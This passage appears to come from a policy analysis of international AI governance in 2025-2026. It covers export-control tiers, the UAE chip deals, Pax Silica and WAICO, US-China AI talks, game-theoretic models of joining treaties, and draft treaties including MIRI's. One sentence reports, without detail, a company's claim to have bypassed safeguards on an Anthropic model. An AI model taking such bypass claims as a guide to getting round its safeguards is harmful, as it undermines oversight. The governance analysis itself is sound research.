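| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and 18 allies, such as Britain, Japan and Norway | Almost unrestricted |
| 2 | Most other countries, including India, Israel, Poland, Singapore and the UAE | About 50,000 chips per country through 2027, with exceptions for small orders and approved companies |
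| 3 | China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes | Almost none |

A government in the middle tier could double its limit from about 50,000 chips to about 100,000 by signing an agreement with Washington on export controls and technology security. The rule therefore explicitly rewarded alignment with the United States. It also left some close partners, including several EU members, with less access than their neighbours.

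The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to comply. That left the older licensing system in place and allowed the White House to bargain with each country separately.

The UAE got the first large deal that same week. The American and Emirati governments announced a campus of AI data centres in Abu Dhabi that would eventually draw 5 gigawatts of power, roughly the output of five nuclear reactors. Reuters reported that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth for the Emirati company G42 and the rest for American companies operating there. Over three years that would total 1.5 million chips, thirty times the limit under Biden's rule. In return, the UAE promised to finance American data centres at least as large as those it built at home.

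Deliveries needed licences, which came slowly. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, about a third of the annual share that Reuters had described. Humain, a Saudi company, got permission for the same number. Both had to meet security and reporting requirements. Approving chips in batches preserves American leverage, because officials can slow the next batch without announcing a penalty or breaking a promise.

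Countries can also gain access to American chips without aligning with the United States. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing applications to sell Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip one generation behind the best, to China case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. It limited the quantity to half of what the seller shipped to American customers, and arranged for the US government to collect 25% of the value. China, which had joined no American coalition, got this access because the administration wanted the revenue and wanted Chinese companies to keep depending on American hardware.

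### When partners lost access too

On 12 June 2026 Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, sent Anthropic an order barring foreigners from two of its models. The order tested whether friendly governments could count on their access. An official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the department acted after another company claimed to have bypassed the safeguards on one of the models, Mythos, and after Anthropic had declined to pause the release.

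The order made no exception for Pax Silica members. Britain, Japan and the UAE lost access to the models along with every non-member, so for those 18 days membership gave them no advantage in obtaining the product for which they most needed it. The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

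During the ban, at the G7 summit in France, Lutnick proposed giving "trusted partners" privileged access to the newest models. CEPA's *US AI Export Controls Cause Furor* suggests that cooperation with allies might be the only realistic way to control such models, but warns of a risk in turning access into a privilege. The proposal would have created the material reward that Pax Silica lacks and given Washington another benefit it could withdraw.

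Critics thought the ban had damaged American influence. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, told Axios that it undermined the government's programme for exporting American AI (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026). Kerry made a similar argument in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* (2026) and pointed to other countries' growing desire for their own AI. Participants in a private discussion on 23 July, summarised by Tanner and colleagues, said that many Pax Silica signatories wanted reassurance about future access and that several companies were turning to Chinese models where American ones were less accessible or affordable.

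### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries, including Brazil, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Russia and South Africa, signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish it. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony, although WAICO is outside the UN system (Caixin Global, *China Launches Shanghai-Based AI Governance Body With 29 Founding Nations*, 2026).

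Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) reports that eight more countries signed at the end of July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. That brought the total to at least 37 countries, more than Pax Silica had after its June summit.

WAICO has a more formal legal basis than Pax Silica. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai. States normally create such a body by treaty. The ministry calls the signatories founding members but does not explain when the agreement takes effect or how many ratifications it needs.

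The stated aims of China's organisation include promoting global AI governance and, according to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), increasing access to AI technologies and services. CISS's *From Shanghai to the World* (2026) records that the July conference where China launched the organisation also produced an offer of 5,000 AI training places for developing countries. Divided equally among the organisation's 37 members, that would be about 135 places each.

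Participants in the July discussion dismissed WAICO as being for show, with no clear commitments, no Western members and few African ones. The last complaint seems unfair, since The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* counts ten African countries among the 29 founders. They argued more convincingly that China helps other countries more by releasing open-weight models than through diplomacy. A country doesn't have to join WAICO to use those models, and China cannot easily take them back from a country that leaves.

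China also has less hardware to offer. Tanner and colleagues report that the UN's scientific panel on AI estimated the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. Chinese companies were themselves trying to buy more American chips. WAICO's appeal to poorer countries is therefore mostly political, because it offers them a founding role in an organisation that Washington does not control.

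### What the United Arab Emirates could lose

The UAE joined Pax Silica in January 2026, then signed the Call for Control in September and the San Francisco Declaration in November. The UAE does not appear in reports of WAICO's membership.

The UAE has already changed its policy to secure American technology. The Emirati AI company G42 once used Huawei equipment and invested in Chinese technology firms. Under American pressure, it began removing the equipment and sold the investments, and in April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it. Microsoft later put its total spending in the UAE from 2023 to 2029 at $15.2 billion. These decisions came well before Pax Silica existed, so the UAE's membership was more a result of its alignment with the United States than a cause of it.

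If the UAE left Pax Silica, it would lose no chips under the terms of the declaration, because its chip licences come from the US Commerce Department and its campus comes from a separate deal. But officials in Washington would probably see the departure as a sign that the UAE was moving towards China, and they could delay the next licences. Although chips already in Abu Dhabi would keep working, a long delay would leave the campus, which the UAE wants as a source of income after oil, with buildings and power but too few chips.

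The country would lose no chips, money or trade by leaving the Call for Control. Leaving might embarrass its government, which will host the AI summit in 2028 (The National, *New global AI declaration*, 2026) and wants other countries to trust it with their data. The country also loses little by staying out of WAICO, because it has more advanced AI companies than most members, does not need training places, and can use Chinese open-weight models anyway.

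For the UAE, the American relationship is worth far more than either of the others. But not every American partner has to avoid China's organisation. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica at the summit where Landau attacked WAICO. Three weeks later it sent its AI minister to Shanghai to sign WAICO's founding agreement, and in September it signed the Call for Control. There is no available evidence that Washington or Beijing penalised it. Both may tolerate double membership while the commitments are this light, and each has a reason not to push a country with large mineral reserves towards the other.

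### Adding a supplier's reaction to the participation condition

A government deciding whether to join a safety agreement that a leading AI state opposes has to consider how that state might respond. Let A be the value of the technology it could withhold, and t the amount by which joining raises the chance that it does so. A government then joins when

G − C + X(m) ≥ tA.

The hypothetical state in the earlier example had G = 1, C = 4 and X = 10m, and joined once the coalition held 30% of the markets and suppliers it needed. Suppose American chips and models are worth 20 to this state, and joining raises the risk of losing them by 10 percentage points. The right side is then 0.1 × 20 = 2, and the threshold rises from 30% to 50%.

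If the United States stays outside and accounts for 40% of the markets and suppliers the state depends on, m cannot exceed 60%. With t at 0.2, the threshold is 70%, which no coalition without the United States can reach. A fairly small risk can therefore keep a dependent state out of an agreement it would otherwise join.

The documented American threats and restrictions resemble this situation, but they were not responses to a country joining an AI safety agreement. Trump's threat in August 2025 to limit chip exports concerned other countries' digital taxes and regulation, and the Anthropic ban followed a security scare. The UAE, Singapore and Australia all signed the Call for Control and were still welcome in San Francisco eight weeks later.

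Their treatment is only weak evidence of how Washington would respond to a stricter agreement, because the Call did not restrict American companies. A treaty that required the UAE to limit what OpenAI or Microsoft could train in Abu Dhabi would give Washington a much stronger reason to object. Washington might not have to say so, because a government that waits for export licences every few months can work out the risk for itself. If that government stays out of the treaty as a result, there will be no public threat to document.

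Withholding technology would also hurt the supplier, because American companies would lose sales and their customers would have more reason to buy from China or build their own systems. In the example, if Chinese models and chips could replace half of what the state lost, A would fall to 10. The threshold at t = 0.2 would then drop from 70% to 50%, which a coalition without the United States could reach. States that join at the same time are also harder to punish than a state that joins alone, because cutting off twenty customers at once would seriously damage an export programme meant to make the world depend on American AI.

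## Why the United States and China weigh joining differently

Most governments considering a safety agreement have to think about how their American or Chinese AI suppliers would react. The United States and China build their own frontier AI, so each worries mainly about the other. In 2026 their leaders agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but neither agreed to limit what its companies build.

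### The September summit in Washington

Before the 2026 talks, American and Chinese officials had held one formal meeting on AI risk, in Geneva in May 2024, and it produced no agreement. The 2026 talks grew out of trade negotiations. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side, and *Bessent says a U.S.-China AI dialogue framework is now on paper* (Mark, 2026) names Vice-Premier He Lifeng as his counterpart. They met in New York the weekend before President Xi Jinping's state visit, and the Americans proposed an emergency hotline for AI. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid and constructive.

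Xi's three-day visit produced two results on AI: the dialogue and a communication channel for incidents. The two governments used different names for the technology. The White House said both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Chinese text still uses "AI", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026), which quotes both versions.

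A hotline is an easy agreement to join. It costs almost nothing to keep open, and a government that refuses to join cannot free-ride because it has nobody to call. But the two sides left the details unsettled. Berkowitz noted that nobody had explained which incidents would justify a call or what each side would tell the other. In mid-November the public still did not know who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

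Trump reportedly said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (ChinaTechNews, *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He intended to leave regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is" (Mills, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, 2026). According to China's account of the talks, Xi told him that the two countries could work together to prevent the misuse of AI (Stan, *‘Always under human control’*, 2026).

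### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

On 10 November, the day after the Paris meeting whose declaration the United States did not sign, Bessent told an audience in New York that he wanted the next round of talks with China to include an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before release. This would go further than a hotline because each government would learn something about how the other judges danger, but both would still be free to release whatever models they liked.

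Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, which Xiong (2026) edited for Guangming Online, Xi asked for coordination against AI's security risks and said more generally that AI must stay under human control. This account includes no promise about military operations, so it is unclear whether Beijing considers itself bound by one.

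Even in Bessent's version, the commitment is narrow. A general can satisfy it by ordering an attack, whatever the drones then do on their own. That same week in Geneva, American diplomats were resisting a mandate to negotiate binding rules on autonomous weapons. The Shenzhen promise resembles one Xi made with President Biden in November 2024, when both said humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

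Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new curbs would test the improvement in relations. The leaders expected to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Opposite positions on the United Nations

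At the APEC summit in Shenzhen, Trump told the other leaders that the United States would not allow measures that "control and stifle" AI. Reports differ on what he was rejecting. Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relies on White House press pool reports, reports that he opposed "any form of robust regulation". Anadolu Agency's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) reports, in Turkish translation, that he opposed "globalist regulation". The first wording would rule out strict American laws as well as treaties, while the second would fit his earlier attacks on international schemes.

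American votes at the UN match the second. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a dialogue among governments. It approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with China in favour and only the United States and Paraguay against.

China's stated policy is that the UN should be the main forum for governing AI and that developing countries should have an equal voice there. China gives up little by taking this position, because the panel writes assessments, the dialogue cannot bind anyone, and neither deals with military AI. China also has many friendly governments in the General Assembly, where every state has one vote. It abstained when the Assembly voted in 2023 and 2024 on autonomous weapons, an issue that affected its own armed forces. The two governments therefore disagree more about who should discuss AI than about inspections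 of their companies, which neither has offered to allow.

### The participation condition for a leading AI state

In the earlier example of the participation condition, G − C + X(m) ≥ 0, a state with no lead in AI had a safety gain of G = 1 and a compliance cost of C = 4.

G and C are both larger for a leading AI state. Its own companies build the dangerous models, so restraining them makes the state noticeably safer. Let G be 8. But the state would also give up revenue, military uses and its lead over its rival, so let C be 30. X stays at 10m.

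If the entire rest of the world joined and applied full pressure, m would be 1 and the result would be 8 − 30 + 10 = −12, so the state would still stay out. Recruiting more middle powers therefore doesn't help.

Suppose the rival accepts the same limits. In this example, half of C was the danger of falling behind that rival, so C drops to 15, which covers lost sales, lost military uses and the exposure of company secrets to inspectors. The state joins if 8 − 15 + 10m ≥ 0, or m ≥ 0.7.

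C, what a state gives up by joining, falls only if each state's promise to obey the limits depends on the other's. If the rival would obey them whether or not the first state joined, the first state could stay outside and pull ahead, and joining would mean giving up that opportunity.

In a reciprocal deal, the safety a state gains from its rival's restraint also affects its decision to join, because that restraint ends if the state leaves. Normally, the safety that comes from other states' restraint makes no difference to the decision. If the rival's restraint is worth 7 to the first state, then 8 + 7 − 15 = 0, and it is willing to join without outside pressure. Two leading states that trusted each other to comply could therefore make a deal without anyone else.

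The United States and China do not trust each other, so whether either joins depends on verification. Complying costs a state 15 if its rival obeys and 30 if it does not. If v is the state's estimate of the chance that its rival obeys, its expected compliance cost is 15v + 30(1 − v), or 30 − 15v. Leaving aside the value of the rival's restraint, the state needs a coalition of m ≥ 2.2 − 1.5v.

| Confidence that the rival obeys | Expected C | Coalition share needed |
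|---|---|---|
| 100% | 15 | 0.70 |
| 90% | 16.5 | 0.85 |
| 80% | 18 | 1.00 |
| 70% | 19.5 | impossible |

Below 80% confidence, the state stays out regardless of what other countries do. Satellite images can reveal a large data centre, but not whether its chips are training a forbidden model or serving customers. Inspectors could find out more, but they would also see more secrets. Better verification can therefore raise both v and the remaining part of C.

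### RAND's model of the race

In *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) of RAND, an American policy research organisation, model the same problem as a race between two identical countries to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). They define AGI as AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Each country chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that neglects safety, without knowing the other's choice.

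Exactly one country wins the race and receives A, while the other receives a smaller amount, B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the other wins with probability x, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both lose c, the expected harm from a catastrophe.

With the invented values A = 100, B = 40 and x = 0.3, the expected payoffs, first country first, are:

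| | Second country: baseline | Second country: accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| First country: baseline | 70, 70 | 58 − c, 82 − c |
| First country: accelerated | 82 − c, 58 − c | 70 − c, 70 − c |

If c is 5, a country gets 70 when both hold back and 77 when it alone accelerates. If its rival accelerates, it gets 65 by accelerating too and 53 by holding back. Both therefore accelerate and get 65 each, although both could have had 70. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does best by refusing to cooperate, even though both would be better off if they cooperated.

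If c is 20, accelerating alone brings only 62, so neither country wants to break a careful arrangement. But two countries that are already racing will also keep racing, because one that slows down alone drops from 50 to 38. The dilemma has become a coordination game, like the one a trade ban on outsiders can create. This happens whenever c exceeds (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is 12 here.

Racing remains stable however great the danger because the model assumes that the first country to race causes all of the expected damage, c. A second racer adds nothing to c, so it has no safety reason to hold back. If it added more than 12, each country would do better to stay careful even while its rival raced. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among those that future work could change. It seems doubtful for AI, since two careless programmes create two chances of an accident.

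In the model, both countries also have the same estimate of the danger, c. If one country puts c at 20 and the other puts it at 5, the less worried country accelerates and the more worried one follows. Exchanging testing methods could therefore matter if it led American and Chinese officials to similar estimates.

In a second version, the countries choose again each round until one of them builds AGI. If one accelerates, the other can punish it by accelerating in every later round. This threat can keep both careful if AGI is probably many rounds away and careful development benefits them more in the meantime than mutual racing. The threat does little to deter acceleration when AGI may arrive in the next round. Punishment also requires each country to detect the other's acceleration, so Abraham and colleagues consider verification even more important when decisions repeat.

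### Sharing technology with the follower

The countries in RAND's model are identical, unlike the United States and China. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft from the Centre for the Governance of AI, models one state with a head start that can share its discoveries with the other.

Each state can pay for research in each period. Research sometimes yields an advance and sometimes causes an accident that hurts both states. Any advance might be "transformative AI", which has lasting benefits for the winner and lasting harms for the loser. Under the proposed bargain, the follower stops its research, and the leader hands over one older discovery each time it makes a new one. The gap between them stays constant, only the leader's research can cause accidents, and the leader is certain to reach transformative AI first. If either state breaks the deal, the race resumes.

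In one of their computed cases, the deal works only when the follower is two discoveries behind. A follower only one behind has too good a chance of winning to stop, while a leader three or more ahead feels safe enough to keep its discoveries for itself. They call this the Goldilocks effect.

High stakes can make a deal more likely. When the penalty for losing the race in the model was cut from 4 to 1 for both states, with everything else unchanged, the follower would accept the deal at any gap, but the leader would never offer it. The leader had less to fear from a race, so it had less reason to offer a deal to prevent one.

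The result depends on the follower's ability to start racing again. If the leader paid in money instead, its lead would grow every year until the follower was no longer a threat and the leader could stop paying. A follower that foresees this refuses the money. Sharing discoveries keeps the follower close enough to remain a threat, which gives the leader a reason to keep sharing. The deal can sometimes hold even when one side cannot check on the other, for example when transformative AI is probably far off and a secret programme would risk a damaging accident.

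Stafford and Trager compare the bargain to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which states without nuclear weapons promised not to build them and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. The nuclear powers already had their weapons when the treaty was made. An equivalent AI deal would require China to give up the race before anyone had won it, and to accept the lasting loss that the state in second place suffers in the model. It would also require Washington to send China valuable technology while the Commerce Department is restricting more of it. The exchange of testing methods is the closest thing to technology sharing that the two governments discussed in 2026, and it offers a follower far less than the technology itself would.

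### Should the United States abstain?

Bessent argues that an American technological lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he says hackers already use. On this view, an agreement that slowed American companies would make the United States less safe even if China signed it, because China might cheat and American restraint would be easier to observe. American companies publish more, face lawsuits and have employees who talk to reporters.

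The economic incentive to stay out is also large, but smaller than the usual figures suggest. Abraham and colleagues cite an estimate that AI could be worth $17.1 trillion to $25.6 trillion a year worldwide. Much of that would come from businesses using AI in ordinary work. A limit on the most dangerous new models would not affect most existing uses, so the United States would give up only part of its share.

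Those who favour an agreement reply that the American lead does not protect Americans from an accident in an American laboratory or from a stolen American model. They also argue that the lead is temporary and that Washington should bargain while it has one. Estimates of the lead depend on the measure. Stanford University's AI Index reported in 2025 that the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one in a popular user ranking had shrunk from 9.3% to 1.7% in about a year. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023. A lead of a few months could disappear while countries negotiate a treaty, which weakens the case for protecting it whatever the consequences. But if transformative AI were close, a few months might decide who reached it first.

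The United States could also lose influence over the rules by staying out. This risk is smaller for it than for other countries, because hosts have repeatedly softened texts in the hope of an American signature. The risk would grow if other governments agreed on a testing standard and required it for sales in their markets, as the EU does. American companies would then have to meet a standard that their own government had not helped to write.

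The argument about accidents seems the strongest to me of those for joining, but it supports a reciprocal agreement and not a unilateral one.

### What changes when a state is behind

China is behind the United States in AI, so it would give up less today by accepting limits on the most advanced models. If the limits slowed American companies more than Chinese ones, China could gain ground by joining. This helps explain why Xi can call for AI to stay under human control while Trump warns against regulation.

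As the follower, China also has a reason to refuse. An agreement that froze both countries at their present level would keep it in second place, and a cap on computing power would favor the United States, which already has more. Beijing might therefore prefer rules on how companies use and test models over limits on how powerful those models may become. If Washington wants to preserve its lead, it has reason to prefer the limits.

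The United States could offer China better chips in exchange for restraint, but Washington has shown no wish to do so, and the offer becomes less attractive each year that China spends replacing American hardware. Bessent said that Nvidia's H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence, but that Chinese companies had ordered few of them while China built its own supply. He thought Chinese chipmakers were "probably many years behind". If he is right, better chips would still be a valuable reward.

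### Pressure on the American government at home

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed a joint statement, adding to the warnings from inside the industry. Their employers have to listen because these employees know the technology and are hard to replace, but the administration doesn't have to unless their views reach Congress or the voters.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes three major proposals from members of Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

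| Proposal | Main sponsor | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Requires approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | A discussion draft with one Republican backer | Puts government evaluators inside companies and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

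Opinion polls show support for regulation in general. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. But most respondents also thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. A president can cite the same poll to justify either signing an agreement with China or refusing one.

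Opponents of strict AI rules are better funded than most campaigns for AI safety. Leading the Future, a political committee backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million to oppose candidates who favour such rules. But the industry is divided. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports regulation, and both Anthropic and OpenAI signed the Paris Declaration. Officials who see AI mainly as a contest with China have an easier argument to make, since any limit on American companies can look like helping China.

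### Pressure in China

Chinese leaders face no competitive elections, and the Chinese public is more enthusiastic about AI than the American public. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents said AI products brought more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. The Chinese sample was more urban and educated than the country's population, and people may hesitate to criticise a technology that their government promotes. Even so, little evidence suggests that staying outside an agreement would reduce public support for the leadership.

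Experts and companies have more influence on Chinese policy than voters do. Seventeen Chinese companies signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024, and the government already requires providers to register public chatbots and label AI-generated content. Testing rules would therefore fit existing practice, but foreign inspectors would not, because the leadership guards its control over information and the companies that hold it.

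### Whether domestic pressure has moved policy

Pressure has probably changed what the leaders discuss. Before the September summit, the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) said concern about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda. The hotline followed weeks of calls for stricter rules from prominent people in technology and politics. But the Biden administration had opened talks with China in 2024 without comparable pressure, so the 2026 dialogue might have happened anyway. Trump continued to refuse new guardrails from September to November.

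In the worked example, suppose the rival is bound and accounts for a tenth of the leading state's markets and suppliers, and nobody else joins. Leaving aside the safety from the rival's restraint, the leading state's net payoff from joining is 8 − 15 + 1 = −6. It would not join until staying out carried a domestic cost of 6. In the earlier example, a domestic cost of 1 made a noticeable difference to a state with no lead.

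Domestic law could affect the United States' decision to join more than domestic anger does. The EU ratified the Council of Europe's convention easily because EU AI law already covered most of the duties. If an American law imposed 6 of the 15 units of compliance cost and delivered 3 of the 8 units of safety, an international agreement would add only the remaining 9 units of cost and 5 of safety. The United States would then join at m = 0.4 instead of 0.7, if China was also bound. None of the three proposals has become law, and any that passed Congress would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses to override his veto.

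## Draft AI treaties that would penalise countries outside them

By late 2026, no AI agreement between governments denied trade or technology to countries outside it. Researchers have drafted treaties that would, based on models such as civil aviation rules and nuclear arms control.

The table compares four drafts. The last comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California research group whose leaders expect superhuman AI to kill everyone if companies build it with current methods.

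| Draft | First members | What members gain | What outsiders lose | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certification scheme, 2023 | A few large markets | Free trade in AI products, help with regulation | Sales to members, possibly chips | Each member's trade laws |
| Chips for Peace, 2024 | The United States and its democratic allies | Access to AI, computing power or cash | Chips, cloud computing, high-risk models | Members' export controls |
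| Conditional AI Safety Treaty, 2025 | Countries with AI safety institutes | Checks on one another's riskiest models | Depends on the incentives members add | A network of institutes |
| MIRI draft, 2025 | The United States and China | The right to own and run large groups of AI chips | Chips, chipmaking equipment, research help | The United States and China, and any member in an emergency |

### Certifying countries instead of companies

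Civil aviation already penalises countries for weak regulation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits national regulators, and the United States runs its own assessments. In 2021 the United States downgraded Mexico's safety rating, and Mexican airlines could not add flights to the United States until it restored the rating in 2023. Their government's failings hurt the airlines, which gave them a reason to demand better regulation.

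*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a similar system for AI. An International AI Organization would certify countries whose regulation met an agreed standard. That standard might require licences for data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips and for models trained with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries chips.

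The first members would need large markets, because few exporters would care about losing access to a small one. Trager, Kreps and Harack, in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, suggest starting with "just a few major players".

A trade ban normally tempts each member to keep trading while the others refuse. The scheme can remove this temptation by making enforcement a condition of certification. A member that kept importing from an uncertified country would lose its own certificate and its free access to the other members' markets. But if one of the largest markets left, the others would have less to lose by following it, and the scheme could collapse.

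Poor countries could comply cheaply by asking the new organisation to monitor their companies for them. As a precedent, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained people in the Kyrgyz Republic after ICAO audited the country in 2016. Countries with frontier AI companies would keep their own inspectors, so they would not have to show foreigners how those companies build their models.

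The import ban would run into the same problem as the ozone treaty's proposed ban on goods made with CFCs. Customs officers could not tell by looking at a car whether it was designed with an uncertified model, so they would have to trust what exporters declared. The scheme also exempts AI that a state builds for military or intelligence purposes, so a government could keep a dangerous project outside the scheme by moving it into a ministry.

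### Chips for Peace

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) is named after President Eisenhower's 1953 Atoms for Peace speech, which led to international rules for civilian nuclear technology. Members of the proposed agreement would promise to regulate frontier AI at home, to share its benefits, and to stop outsiders from undercutting the first two promises.

The United States and its democratic allies would start the coalition because together they contribute more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain. They could deny outsiders chips, large amounts of cloud computing and the trained parameters of high-risk models. A member that broke the safety rules could be expelled and lose access to the same resources. Inspectors from a central organisation and reviewers from other members would check compliance.

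The United States already uses licences to limit access to advanced chips, but O'Keefe would tie access to safety rules and give allies some protection against "the unilateral impulses of more powerful member states". Allies might want that protection because an American order in June 2026 cut them off from two Anthropic models.

The penalty works poorly against the coalition's leader, the United States, because the other members could hardly expel the country whose companies design most AI chips. O'Keefe also warns that governments may be lenient with their national champions, or build frontier AI themselves and regulate it less strictly than they would a private company's.

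### A treaty that restricts only dangerous projects

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Scholefield and colleagues recommend, would require audits of any model trained with more than a set amount of computation. Auditors would examine the model, the developer's security and its internal governance. An international network of AI safety institutes could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable. Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Singapore, the United States and the EU had such institutes or similar bodies by early 2025, which makes them natural founders.

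Two governments that disagree about the danger could both find the treaty attractive. If a country would lose 30 units from a pause and its government sees a 10% chance of a pause, it expects to lose 3. A government that sees a 90% chance expects to lose 27, but also believes the treaty prevents a disaster.

The bargain depends on the audits, but Britain's institute has said current tests cannot certify a system as safe. Researchers disagree about whether regulators should have to produce convincing evidence of danger before a pause, or developers should have to produce evidence of safety to avoid one. Requiring evidence of safety would lead to many more pauses and make joining a greater burden for countries with frontier companies.

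The institutes would have no authority over a developer in a country outside the treaty, so a pause alone would give outsiders an advantage. Scholefield and colleagues treat incentives, like auditing and verification, as a separate process that supports an agreement. An outsider's losses would depend on which incentives members chose.

### What the MIRI draft asks of members

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen draft articles for a much stricter treaty. It would stop progress, possibly for decades, towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

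Members would ban any training run above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the upper limit by mid-2025, including V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained with about 3 × 10^24 operations. Members could keep running those models but could not retrain them heavily. The draft would also ban research that would make training much more efficient.

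Within 120 days, every member would have to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into a declared and monitored facility. Private companies could still own the chips.

An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would run the agreement and pay its regular budget. A small country would pay nothing towards that budget but would have no vote. It would have to trust those two governments with the rules it followed, because the Council could amend the treaty by its own consensus, without the other members' acceptance.

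### An outsider's path through the articles

Imagine a country with a national AI company and a data centre holding 10,000 H100s. It refuses to join.

Under Articles I and VI, members would normally refuse to sell the company AI chips or the equipment to make them. They would also need authorisation to sell it other chips made with 28-nanometre or finer processes, a category that includes the processors in phones. The company's existing data centre would keep working, but AI chips usually become obsolete within a few years. The company could still rent monitored chips in member countries, unless members banned that too.

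The company would also lose outside help, because Article VIII forbids members to fund, host, teach, publish or otherwise assist prohibited research. It could not recruit a researcher in a member country for a banned project or pay a laboratory there to run part of it. MIRI also recommends import bans on AI services from outsiders, which would deprive the company of its foreign customers, and wants researchers to risk arrest if they move abroad to evade the ban.

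None of this would stop a project that already had enough chips. Under the draft's assumptions, 16 H100s would take two years to reach the limit of 10^24 operations, while the imaginary country's 10,000 chips would reach it in about 28 hours.

Article XII deals with that danger. If members had credible evidence that the country was working towards superintelligence, they would normally begin with trade sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If these failed or there was no time for them, any member could sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. That member would have to publish its reasons and the conditions for stopping, and it could not use the attack to take territory or change the government. The Executive Council would review the action afterwards.

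The draft bases this power on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter. This is a weak basis because the Charter refers to an armed attack, and a training run is not obviously one. Members could promise not to object to one another's strikes, but a country that never joined would have made no such promise.

Joining and then leaving could leave a country worse off than never joining. A departing member must give a year's notice and, during that year, hand over or disable its large groups of chips and its chipmaking equipment. It could still face attack afterwards if it pursued superintelligence. These terms protect the remaining members but might deter a cautious government from joining.

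Scher and colleagues cite North Korea as a precedent for punishing a country that leaves a treaty, but admit that sanctions did not stop its nuclear programme. Their precedents for using force include the Israeli and American bombing of Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, although Iran was still a member of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### Why the draft needs both leading states inside

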